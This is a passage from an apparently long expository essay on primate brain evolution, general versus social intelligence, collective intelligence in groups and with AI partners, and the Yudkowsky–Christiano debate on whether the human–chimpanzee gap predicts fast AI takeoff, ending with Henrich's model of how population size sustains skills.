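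Powell and colleagues give the best indication of how reliable these results are, because they ran the same analysis on two datasets on primate behaviour. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other. Adding five variables (home range, group size, diet, activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees) raised these figures only to 80% and 75%. Home range, the area over which the animals travel, appeared in all seven of the best models for the full datasets. Group size appeared in two, both of which also included home range, diet and activity by day or night.

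The results varied with the data, though. When Powell and colleagues limited both collections to the same species and used identical brain measurements, diet mattered in one and home range in the other. When they kept only the species in Heinz Stephan and colleagues' 1981 collection of brain measurements, which Dunbar relies on, the best models included both group size and diet. The dispute therefore comes partly from which species each side includes.

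The subtitle of *Whatever you want* calls inconsistent results "the rule, not the exception" in research on primate brain evolution. *Why big brains?* reports that every best-fitting model for primates included diet, and that whole-brain volume was linked to two measures of sociality. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the results also depended on the choice of brain measure. Sociality tended to be associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, and diet with brain size relative to the body.

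### Constraint or cause

According to Smithsonian Magazine, Dunbar responded to the 2017 diet study by arguing that diet constrains brain size while sociality causes it to grow, so a regression shouldn't treat them as competing explanations. He also objected that the team should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain. The first objection is fair. A pay rise may let a family buy a bigger house, but it doesn't explain why they wanted more rooms. Across many families, income might predict house size better than the number of children does, even if every family that moved did so because of a new baby.

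DeCasien partly agreed, telling the magazine that a better diet makes a larger brain possible but does not explain why one would be an advantage. Her explanation for the advantage is that fruit is hard to find, because it grows in scattered patches and ripens at different times. The anthropologist Katherine Milton calculated in 1981 that fruit-eating spider monkeys have to search an area over 25 times as large as leaf-eating howler monkeys do, and spider monkeys' brains are on average more than twice the size. Diet could therefore be both a constraint and a cause, since fruit supplies energy for a larger brain and finding it makes a larger brain useful.

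Several kinds of evidence could separate these roles. If fruit matters only as a source of energy, species that eat equally rich but easily found food should have equally large brains. If the search is what matters, then among species with equally rich diets, those whose food is harder to find should have larger brains. If a change of diet regularly came well before brains grew, it would be hard to argue that the new diet merely supplied the energy for that growth. Tests of animals' abilities would be more direct, because a brain that grew for foraging should be good at remembering places, while one that grew for politics should be good at tracking rivals.

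The home-range result favours foraging as a cause, because a large range means more places to remember and is not itself a source of calories. Large ranges could still be a consequence of large brains, if cleverer animals can use more land.

Grabowski and colleagues' analysis gives more support to the constraint. They objected that the standard regression treats every species as already adapted to its present way of life, when a species that recently changed its diet may still have a brain like its ancestors'. In their model, brain size moves gradually towards whatever suits a species' diet and society. Across 128 species, they found that eating leaves had shrunk brains more than eating fruit had enlarged them. Among species in which both sexes have several mates, a switch to leaves lowered expected brain size by almost half over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, though with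 a wide margin of error. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters need a large gut, which takes energy from the brain. They acknowledge that fruit-eaters could instead have needed large brains to find their food, while leaf-eaters lost theirs because they didn't need them.

The same analysis found that one social factor, mating system, had a large effect. Moving from a system in which animals live apart and a male's range covers several females to one in which both sexes have several mates raised expected brain size about threefold over the same period. Contrary to what Dunbar's measure would suggest, larger groups went with very slightly smaller brains, an effect the paper attributes to lemurs and their relatives.

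In the one direct test of ability, *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013), 96 lemurs from six species that live in groups of different sizes were given two cognitive tasks. Species with larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. This suggests that social demands improved the lemurs' social ability without improving everything else, which fits poorly with Humphrey's proposal that a good laboratory test of social skill should also be a test of high-level intelligence. Results from six lemur species can't settle the matter for apes, however.

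### The timing of brain growth

According to the brain lag hypothesis, bodies grow first and brains catch up later, because large bodies use energy more efficiently and leave some to spare. In 1999 Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn compared pairs of related species and found no such lag. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, reanalysed their data with newer estimates of when each pair had split. He found that the longer ago two species had split, the larger the difference in their brains was relative to the difference in their bodies. In monkeys and apes, brains kept growing past the size expected for the body. Differences in relative brain size also correlated with differences in group size (0.61) and in the amount of fruit eaten (0.42).

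Dunbar argues that species that moved into dangerous habitats protected themselves from predators by living in larger groups. These groups required larger brains, and richer food supplied the energy for them. He tested the six possible causal orderings of group size, brain size and body size, and only the one in which group size drives brain size and brain size drives body size passed. This result is more specific than the old correlation, but it infers a historical sequence from living species, using at most 31 pairs. Before he sorted the pairs into grades, the time since they split explained only about 20% of the variation.

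Fossils of human ancestors can be dated. Dunbar finds that australopithecines, the ape-like forerunners of our genus, had brains roughly in line with the trend in other primates. Relative brain size then rose sharply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago, as early humans moved into more open country. He dates the shift to a meat-based diet from about 2 million years ago. That order would fit his view that diet supported growth that something else had set off, but half a million years is a narrow gap in such a sparse fossil record. Group size also can't be determined from skulls, so Dunbar infers larger groups from the danger of open country.

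Nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational, as Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*. In *Nature* in 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead built a mathematical model in which a growing female divides her energy between her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction. Her brain uses energy but also acquires skills that bring in more. How much they bring in depends on the mix of challenges she faces: getting food alone, getting it with others, competing for it as an individual and competing for it as a member of a group. They then looked for the mix that would produce brains and bodies of human size. Ecological challenges made up the largest share, cooperation a smaller one and competition between groups a minor one. Competition between individuals, which drives the Machiavellian arms race, seemed unimportant.

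These shares come from the model that best reproduces human measurements, and they could change under different assumptions about how skill turns into food. González-Forero has since revised this account with a model that follows evolution over many generations. In it, brains expand as a by-product of selection on other traits, given a difficult environment and what looks like cumulative culture. If that is right, no challenge selected directly for big brains, and it is a mistake to ask which one did.

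### The cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the choice between social and practical intelligence, developing an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore put forward in 1987. Almost everything an animal eats comes from other living things, which have evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators normally overcome these defences by evolving ways around them, which takes many generations. Humans can work out how a prey animal behaves, invent a trap and organise a hunt within a lifetime, and their prey can't evolve fast enough to keep up.

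Three abilities make this possible: technical know-how, cooperation between non-relatives, and language. Pinker argues that they evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the knowledge, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Language makes such teaching easy, so knowledge is well suited to trade, and trading it gives people a reason to cooperate. Cooperation makes language more useful, since there is little point in sharing information with an enemy. People who have more knowledge worth sharing also gain more from language and cooperation.

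He illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö men hunting an armadillo. The men know a burrow is in use when they see a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They smoke the armadillo out with slow-burning material from old termite nests, find the other exits by watching where smoke rises, and seal them. On one hunt, after the men had dug several holes in the wrong place, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They marked the spot, dug there and found the animal. This hunt involved quite a lot of creative reasoning, though the men also depended on inherited technique and on one another. Humphrey had doubted that foraging calls for much creative reasoning.

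The cognitive niche theory fits the mixed results better than diet or group life alone does, but it is also harder to refute, because evidence for either cause supports it. Pinker concedes that statistical comparison across species can't test the full theory, because no other species has the whole combination of traits. He proposes looking in the human genome for signs of selection on genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. Finding them would count against theories that a single mutation or culture alone produced these abilities. It would not show whether one ability evolved first and led to the others, which is what Humphrey and his critics disagree about.

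### What an organ evolved for and what it can do

All these studies except the lemur experiment and the hunting reports use brain size as a rough measure of intelligence. Elephants and whales, for example, have larger brains than humans. Correcting for body size creates other problems. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that, of capuchin monkeys and gorillas, the species with the larger brain for its body size has the weaker cognitive abilities. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* recommends studying particular regions and particular mental operations, since regions can grow at different rates. Powell and colleagues doubt that correlations between brain size and behaviour can reveal what selection favoured at all.

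Even if better data proved Dunbar right about why human brains grew, the resulting mind need not be mainly a social tool. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, noted that people can do law and science although none of their ancestors survived by doing either. He concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. Humphrey and Pinker argue instead that people put old abilities to new uses, although they disagree about where those abilities came from.

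Humphrey thinks scientific and philosophical systems come from essentially the same intelligence that first dealt with companions and rivals. He thinks people still apply social reasoning to things that aren't social. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red has kept losing behaves as if the wheel must eventually give in, as a person might. The habit can also be useful. A gardener adjusts to how a plant responds, and the plant responds to the care. This is close enough to a social exchange that Humphrey suspects farming may have begun with people treating plants as partners.

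Pinker starts from a wider set of abilities, including reasoning about space and force, and argues that people apply them to new subjects by analogy. For example, people say that a meeting went from three to four o'clock, just as they say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul. They can also infer that an object that has moved is no longer in its original place, and that money that has changed hands no longer belongs to its original owner. By combining enough of these analogies, people can reason about things that played no part in their evolution.

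Under either account, social pressure could produce a mind that is good at physics, and foraging pressure could produce one that is good at politics. The lemur results suggest that this transfer isn't automatic, since lemurs from larger groups did better only on the social task.

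## Do social and general ability separate in test scores?

The lemur experiment compared species, so it can't show whether social and general ability separate within a single species. For humans, psychologists have more than a century of test scores relevant to that question.

### Extracting a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which is the pattern behind the g factor. He summarised the pattern with a single number per person. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* that good scores on one test could have gone with bad scores on another, if practising for one task had made people neglect the others.

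Suppose many people take four tests. Two are social (naming emotions in faces, and predicting what a character in a story will do) and two are non-social (completing patterns, and rotating shapes in the mind). The scores on the two social tests correlate at 0.6, and so do the scores on the two non-social tests. Any social test correlates with any non-social test at only 0.2. In a table, with the social tests first, the correlations are:

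$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.6&1&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&1&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest method of extraction, principal components, looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person:

$$\max_{w}\; w^{\top}Rw \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2+w_4^2=1$$

- $w$ is the list of four weights, one for each test.
- $w^{\top}Rw$ is the variance of the weighted sum, when each test has a variance of 1. The four tests together have a variance of 4.

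The best weights are ½ for every test. The variance is a quarter of the sum of all the numbers in the table, which is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, or 50% of the total. This weighted sum is the general factor, and people who score high on it tend to do well on all four tests. The second factor is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are ½ for the social tests and −½ for the non-social ones, and its variance is 1.2, or 30% of the total. People score high on it if they are better with faces and stories than with patterns and shapes. The last 20% comes from differences between the two tests within each pair.

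So the same scores can contain both a general factor and a separate social ability. We can't tell from the size of the general factor whether a separate social ability exists. If all six correlations in the example were 0.33, the general factor would still account for 50% of the variance, but the other three factors would account for about 17% each, and none of them would be social.

The 50% figure is also high because it includes luck and skills that matter on only one test. Under methods that count only what tests share, the general factor accounts for just 20% of the variance in the example, because a social test and a non-social test correlate at only 0.2. What the social tests share then correlates at 0.33 with what the non-social tests share.

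### Social tests and g

Like the tests in the example, real tests of emotional intelligence use questions that have better and worse answers, such as which feeling a person in a given situation is likely to have. In pooled results from more than 15,000 people, the ability to understand emotions correlated at 0.43 with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The abilities to perceive emotions, manage them and use them to help thinking each correlated at only about 0.2.

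Tests of how well people read others give similar figures. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples with 2,988 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between general intelligence and accuracy at judging others from their behaviour. The most popular adult test of theory of mind, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, shows 36 photographs of the area around people's eyes and asks which of several words fits what each person is thinking or feeling. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of this test in *Eyes and IQ* and found a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence. A later study, *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, found 0.27. In that study, scores on an empathy questionnaire correlated slightly negatively with general intelligence (−0.15), so the result depends a lot on whether a test measures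 social skill or just asks people about it.

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in g account for about 6% of the differences in Eyes scores. A correlation this low could mean that the abilities are separate, but it can also come from a bad test. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect, a true correlation of 0.33 will show up as 0.24. The Eyes test has this problem. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that its items often agree poorly with one another and that many people score near the top. They also note that it partly measures vocabulary, since a participant who doesn't know what "despondent" means can't choose it. Measuring vocabulary would raise the correlation with intelligence, while low reliability would lower it, and nobody can correct for both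 errors with much confidence.

Better evidence comes from comparing many social tests with many non-social ones. If social ability is partly separate, social tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests about shapes, numbers and other things, as in the worked example. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* is a meta-analysis that found the two kinds of intelligence are distinct. So in human adults, social ability overlaps with general ability but is partly separate from it.

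### Selective difficulties

Correlations describe which abilities usually go together in a population, but people who have trouble with one ability and not the other can show that the two are separable.

In the most famous study, from 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally and Anne task to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children. Four of the autistic children answered correctly, compared with 12 of the children with Down's syndrome. The children with Down's syndrome had a lower average mental age, so general ability didn't explain the difference between these two groups.

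The 1985 study suggests that one particular kind of reasoning about beliefs can develop late in children whose other reasoning is well ahead of it. It does not show that autistic people lack a theory of mind, as many people concluded. Four of the autistic children passed, and many autistic people pass such tasks when they are older. Children's language skills also predict well whether they pass. The Eyes test has a similar weakness when researchers use it to compare autistic and non-autistic people, because any difference in g or vocabulary between the two groups will affect their scores. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the misunderstanding is mutual. Non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, but few tests measure this.

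Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, seems to show the opposite pattern only in part. People with it usually have an intellectual disability and find spatial tasks especially hard, yet many are talkative, very interested in others and good at recognising faces. But in 2000, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan tested whether children with Williams syndrome could understand false beliefs, and the children did no better than others with similar intellectual disabilities. This suggests that enjoying company is different from being able to work out what someone believes.

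Illness in adults is more relevant to whether the abilities are separate in a fully developed mind. In the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, people often lose tact and empathy early, while their memory and spatial ability are less affected. The disease usually damages planning and self-control as well, so it rarely removes social ability alone. All these cases suggest that parts of social ability can fail or survive fairly independently, and they give little support to the idea of a single social faculty that is either present or absent.

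### General intelligence in other animals

If other animals have a g factor, it can't depend on language or school. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). Some of the clearest evidence came from a 2003 study in which Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks. The first factor accounted for 38% of the variance, which is typical of human intelligence tests. Burkart and colleagues concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to check whether the factor means the same thing in animals as in people.

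They also argued that their findings support a version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Young animals build up many of their skills by learning from others, so general learning ability is more useful in a species with more opportunities for social learning. On this account, social life favours general intelligence instead of a special social skill. They added that separate skills can arise in two ways. Some develop automatically, with much the same content in every member of the species. Others are learned deliberately and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. A distinct social factor in the adult human scores above could therefore be the result of years of practice with people rather than innate.

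The journal published 28 commentaries alongside the review. The title of one summarizes the main statistical objection: *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson had shown why. If the mind contains hundreds of small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on many of them, any two tests will have some abilities in common. Their scores will then correlate positively and a general factor will appear, although no single general ability exists. David Shuker and colleagues went further in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. Another commentary, *Theory of mind: A foundational component of human general intelligence*, treated social reasoning as part of general intelligence, at least in humans. If that is right, asking whether the two separate means asking whether a part separates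 from the whole that contains it.

Another commentary argued that researchers on g should not ignore birds, and New Caledonian crows support this view. They make tools in the wild and do well in laboratory tests of physical reasoning. *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (Jelbert, Singh and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they also understand how a partner can help. The researchers trained 12 crows to release food by dropping a stone through a hole in a box. They then placed the box between two cages so that only the crow without the stone could reach the hole. If the crow with the stone passed it over, its partner could drop it in and both would eat.

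All 12 crows started passing stones within 21 trials, but they were probably just putting the stone as close as possible to the hole, as their training had taught them, rather than cooperating. Six of them were then given one stone, which they could pass towards a shared box containing meat or drop into their own box, which contained less attractive dog food. Passing the stone only made sense if there was a crow in the next cage. The crows passed it an average of 6 times out of 20 with a partner there and 4.7 times with the cage empty, a difference that could easily have been chance. Chimpanzees on comparable tasks wait for a partner or fetch one.

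Six birds is a very small sample, and Jelbert and colleagues acknowledge that crows in a larger group might behave differently. An animal can also fail to understand one kind of cooperation without being socially inept in general. But the result counts against the view that technical skill is a by-product of social intelligence, since these crows have plenty of technical skill and showed no sign of understanding this kind of cooperation.

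### A general factor for groups

Woolley and colleagues applied Spearman's method to groups instead of individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The first factor, which the researchers named c for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. When the researchers counted only what the tasks shared, the first factor's share fell to 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

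The groups' c scores also predicted how well they did on a new task. In the first study, that task was playing checkers against a computer, and the correlation was 0.52.

The result became famous for the factors that correlated with a high c. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated with c at only 0.15, and the intelligence of the cleverest member at 0.19. The members' average score on the Eyes test correlated at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower c (−0.41, from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking). Groups with more women had a higher c (0.23), largely because the women did better on the Eyes test.

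The gap between 0.26 and 0.15 doesn't establish that a team needs social skill more than general intelligence, because with fewer than 200 groups a gap that small could arise by chance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* also reports that the Eyes test predicts collective intelligence equally well in groups that communicate online and groups that meet in person. People typing messages can't see one another's eyes, so the test must measure something broader than skill at reading faces. That could be theory of mind, as the paper's title says, but it could also be a good vocabulary.

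Bates and Gupta (2016) repeated the research with 106 groups in three studies and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they reported a general factor that accounted for 40% to 50% of the variance, but the members' own IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. Eyes scores, turn-taking and the number of women had no significant relationship with the factor.

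Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) observe in *g versus c* that the tasks on which Bates and Gupta's groups scored most consistently, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns, depend heavily on g in individuals. Clever people can be expected to do well on IQ items when they work together. Tact can matter more when a group plans a shopping trip and each member wants different things. The original team's mix of tasks seems closer to what most groups do, though it is harder to say what a good score on it measures.

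The two sides have since published reviews that disagree. Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, analysed 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted it best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. This claim is more modest than the one from 2010, because individual skill now ranks second.

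However, *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that all 22 studies were the team's own and only about half had been published. This is a serious limitation because an earlier review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. The correlation between members' IQ and c averaged 0.10 in samples from Woolley's circle and 0.32 in independent ones. Rowe and colleagues also found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06. This suggests that c is the better predictor, but the 0.06 figure comes from just five samples, and three older meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance.

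The independent studies also have problems. In a 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues found two factors instead of one and no link with the Eyes test, but they tested only 29 groups. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.26 about one time in four.

Groups probably differ in general ability to some extent. It hasn't been shown whether members' perspective taking contributes more to that ability than their intelligence does, and the safest reading is that both help, in proportions that depend on the task. Even a firm answer would only explain what makes people useful to a group, and someone could improve a team's performance without contributing anything to the solution, for example by noticing who hasn't spoken yet.

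### Ability alone and ability with an AI partner

A cleaner way to separate the two is to test the same people alone and with a partner. An AI model is a convenient partner because every participant can have the same one. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) did this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, with data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from a language model. They used item response theory, a method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question together, so that nobody looks clever merely because they got easy questions. A simplified version is:

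$$P_{ij}^{\text{alone}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},\qquad P_{ij}^{\text{with AI}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i-\beta_j)}}$$

- $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly.
- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question.
- $\theta_i$ is the person's ability when working alone.
- $\kappa_i$ is the same person's ability when working with the AI.

Two people might each have an even chance of answering a question alone, so that $\theta_i=\beta_j$. If their abilities with the AI, $\kappa_i$, are 1.3 and 0.5 above the question's difficulty, their chances of success rise to 79% and 62%. A test they took alone would rate them as equal. If $\kappa_i$ were always $\theta_i$ plus the same amount, the second ability would be unnecessary, because a person's solo score would be enough to predict how well they would do with help.

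Riedl and Weidmann report that their data favoured two distinct abilities, solving problems alone and working with an AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to another's perspective did better with the AI but not by themselves. A person's perspective taking also varied from moment to moment, and this affected the quality of the AI's responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. The people with the highest ability still did best overall, but those with lower ability gained the most.

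Perspective taking can help people work with a model even if the model has no perspective. Without believing that it has a mind, a user can notice that it doesn't have access to the diagram in front of them, or that it has interpreted "bank" as a riverbank, and supply the missing information. A good teacher uses the same skill with a confused pupil. For the skill to work, the model only has to behave as though it knows some things and not others.

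The study is a preprint about one kind of problem, and both models are now old. If a newer model prompted users for the missing diagram, they would have less to work out, so the advantage of good perspective takers might shrink. The link between perspective taking and success could also be partly due to a third trait, such as patience or clear writing. The moment-to-moment results make this less likely, since a person's general patience and writing ability don't change much between messages.

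## The gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence about AI

A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. Humans have built nuclear power plants and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Some writers on AI infer that a modest improvement to a machine could bring an equally large jump in power. Their critics reply that this wrongly attributes to individual brains what people have learned from one another over thousands of generations.

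The disagreement affects predictions about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If humans outdo chimpanzees because each human brain is far better at solving problems, a better program might be enough to produce a similar gain in AI. If humans outdo them mainly by pooling knowledge and passing it on, a better program working by itself might gain much less.

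### Yudkowsky's inference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says human brains are four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but thinks size "tells us very little", because most of the cognitive difference almost certainly lies in the brain's algorithms. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an australopithecine into a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

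Yudkowsky treats brain growth as evidence about whether cognitive improvements kept bringing benefits. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If additional thinking brought hardly any benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. The brains of human ancestors grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

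Evolution produced all this through random mutation, without planning ahead. Engineers can plan, and so could an AI able to redesign its own program. Each improvement would also make such an AI better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system either to get stuck early or to start improving very rapidly.

He acknowledges that the evidence for this is qualitative. Fossils can show that larger brains led, on balance, to more surviving offspring, but not how much cleverer each change made its owner. Brains could also have kept growing steadily even if improvements were becoming harder to find, as long as the rewards for intelligence were rising throughout. That would have happened if rivals kept getting smarter, as Humphrey proposed, or if there was more and more to learn from others.

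In a later online debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a small number of changes to a chimpanzee-like animal must have produced a mind that could handle vastly more subjects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that the same mental abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. So he accepts that social rivalry helped to produce human intelligence, but he regards the resulting ability as general.

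### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than world output has ever grown.

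Christiano responds to the chimpanzee argument that chimps are nearly useless "because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favoured surviving and reproducing in a forest. For most of the history of apes, it did not favour the abilities that make science and industry possible, so those abilities did not improve steadily. A trait that nobody is selecting for can change abruptly. For example, a breeder who selects cows only for their milk may suddenly find that the herd is bad-tempered, having missed the small changes he would have noticed if he were also selecting for temperament. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly in machines than it did in apes.

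Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano shows that AI development differs from evolution and then assumes that the difference will make progress smooth. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution produced such general intelligence without selecting for it, small changes with very large effects must exist, and AI researchers might come across one too. He also denies that having most of a design gives a proportionate share of its effects, since he estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

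Both could be right about evolution and still disagree about AI. A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion wrote that a few simple changes probably could have given chimpanzees cumulative culture, since humans evolved, but it doesn't follow that people looking for equivalent changes in AI would overlook them. If thousands of engineers are trying every easy modification that might make a model more useful, they will probably find a powerful one early, while the model is still weak and the gain is small. A sudden jump is more likely if the modification only works in combination with others, or if developers are measuring the wrong thing. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the case for a jump but doesn't rule one out.

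### Lost explorers and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes that human achievements come from the power of individual brains. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of 27 American men, led by Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, ignoring advice from the indigenous Cuna. The men were experienced on the frontier. But when their fishhook broke they couldn't catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, traps and canoes that the Cuna used. They fired guns to signal one another, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the forest as the Cuna's drums did. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes found the rest.

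Strain's men had modern human brains, language and good reason to cooperate, but they lacked the local knowledge that the Cuna had built up over centuries. Such knowledge is part of cumulative culture, which Henrich stresses can work even when nobody understands it. For example, traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was just their custom.

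Henrich calls the network of people who share and recombine such knowledge a group's collective brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that innovation depends on how many people belong to the network, how well connected they are and how differently they think. They cite research on American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents in counties with a more diverse population. But more contact isn't always better, because a well-connected population can settle on one solution before anybody has developed a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century because of Henry Ford's cheap Model T.

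Unlike Humphrey, Henrich thinks perspective taking evolved first for learning from others and was only later used to deceive them. In experiments he cites, children who could use this ability either to learn from a partner or to manipulate them chose to learn, even when this left them worse off. That fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis and Herrmann and colleagues' finding that toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on tests of reasoning about the physical world.

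The story of Strain's party shows that clever people can fail without the right knowledge, but not that the knowledge would be enough without clever people. Yudkowsky himself objects that even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, the animals would probably never understand linear algebra. The human advantage seems to need both a brain that can absorb a great deal and a community with a great deal to teach, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

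The timing of human achievements, however, favours Henrich. Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the leap to science and advanced technology came long after the human and chimpanzee lines split. That leap separates modern humans from early humans, who presumably had roughly the same potential to learn physics. If so, the brain on its own produced nothing like the Moon landing for most of human existence.

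### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich turned the idea of a collective brain into a mathematical model to explain why a population might lose skills. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines a craft such as making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of these becomes the expert whom the next generation copies. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

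$$\Delta\bar z=-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

- $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in average skill from one generation to the next.
- $\alpha$ is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert. It is large for skills that are hard to copy.
- $\beta$ is how widely the learners' results are spread. It is large when people make very different guesses and mistakes.
- $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another.
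- $0.577$ is Euler's constant, which comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich chose for the learners' results.

The second term is how far the best of $N$ learners can be expected to rise above the typical one. It grows with $N$ because a larger group contains more lucky exceptions. If it is bigger than $\alpha$, the new expert surpasses the old one and the craft improves. If it is smaller, the craft declines. The number of learners that keeps skill constant is therefore:

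$$N^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}$$

This gives about 616 learners for a hard skill with $\alpha/\beta=7$ and about 83 for an easier one with $\alpha/\beta=5$. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of $\beta$, for groups of different sizes.

| Learners | Easier skill ($\alpha/\beta=5$) | Harder skill ($\alpha/\beta=7$) |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 200 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
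| 616 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +1.9 |

In the model, if a population of 4,000 learners shrank to 200, its people would keep getting better at the easier craft but gradually lose the harder one, even though nobody had become less intelligent. If people copied the expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill would change more slowly, but the critical number of learners would stay the same.

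Each doubling of the population adds only $0.69\beta$ to the change per generation, whether the group grows from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million, because the change depends on the logarithm of population size.

### The dispute over Tasmania

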